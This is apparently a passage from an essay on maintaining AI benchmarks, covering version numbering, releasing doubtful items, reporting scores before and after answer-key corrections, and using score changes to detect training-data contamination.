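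Every reported score needs to include the benchmark's version number, and old versions should stay available. Epoch AI still offers version 1 of FrontierMath beside the corrected version 2. In April 2025, Scale AI removed questions from Humanity's Last Exam after paying people to find errors in a bug bounty, and kept the earlier set as HLE-preview. Scores also depend on the grader, and Ballon and colleagues suggest treating the dataset, model and grader together as the benchmark.

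Some items remain doubtful even after an audit. Zhai and colleagues released their 689 uncertain questions with notes on why each is doubtful and what kind of expert could settle it. Developers can then report scores with and without these items.

After a correction, the report should give each model's old and new scores. For problems whose statements have not changed, both scores should be computed from the same stored responses. A small change in the average can still affect the ranking. When Guo rescored half of ImageNet-Hard, another filtered image set, against corrected labels, the best model's accuracy changed by 1.0 point, but some of the top ten models moved two places.

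By the score formula, correcting every wrong key raises a model's expected score by e(a − m), so two models with the same true accuracy should gain about the same amount. If one gains much less, it was matching wrong answers in the old key, and its developer should check whether the benchmark was in the training data.
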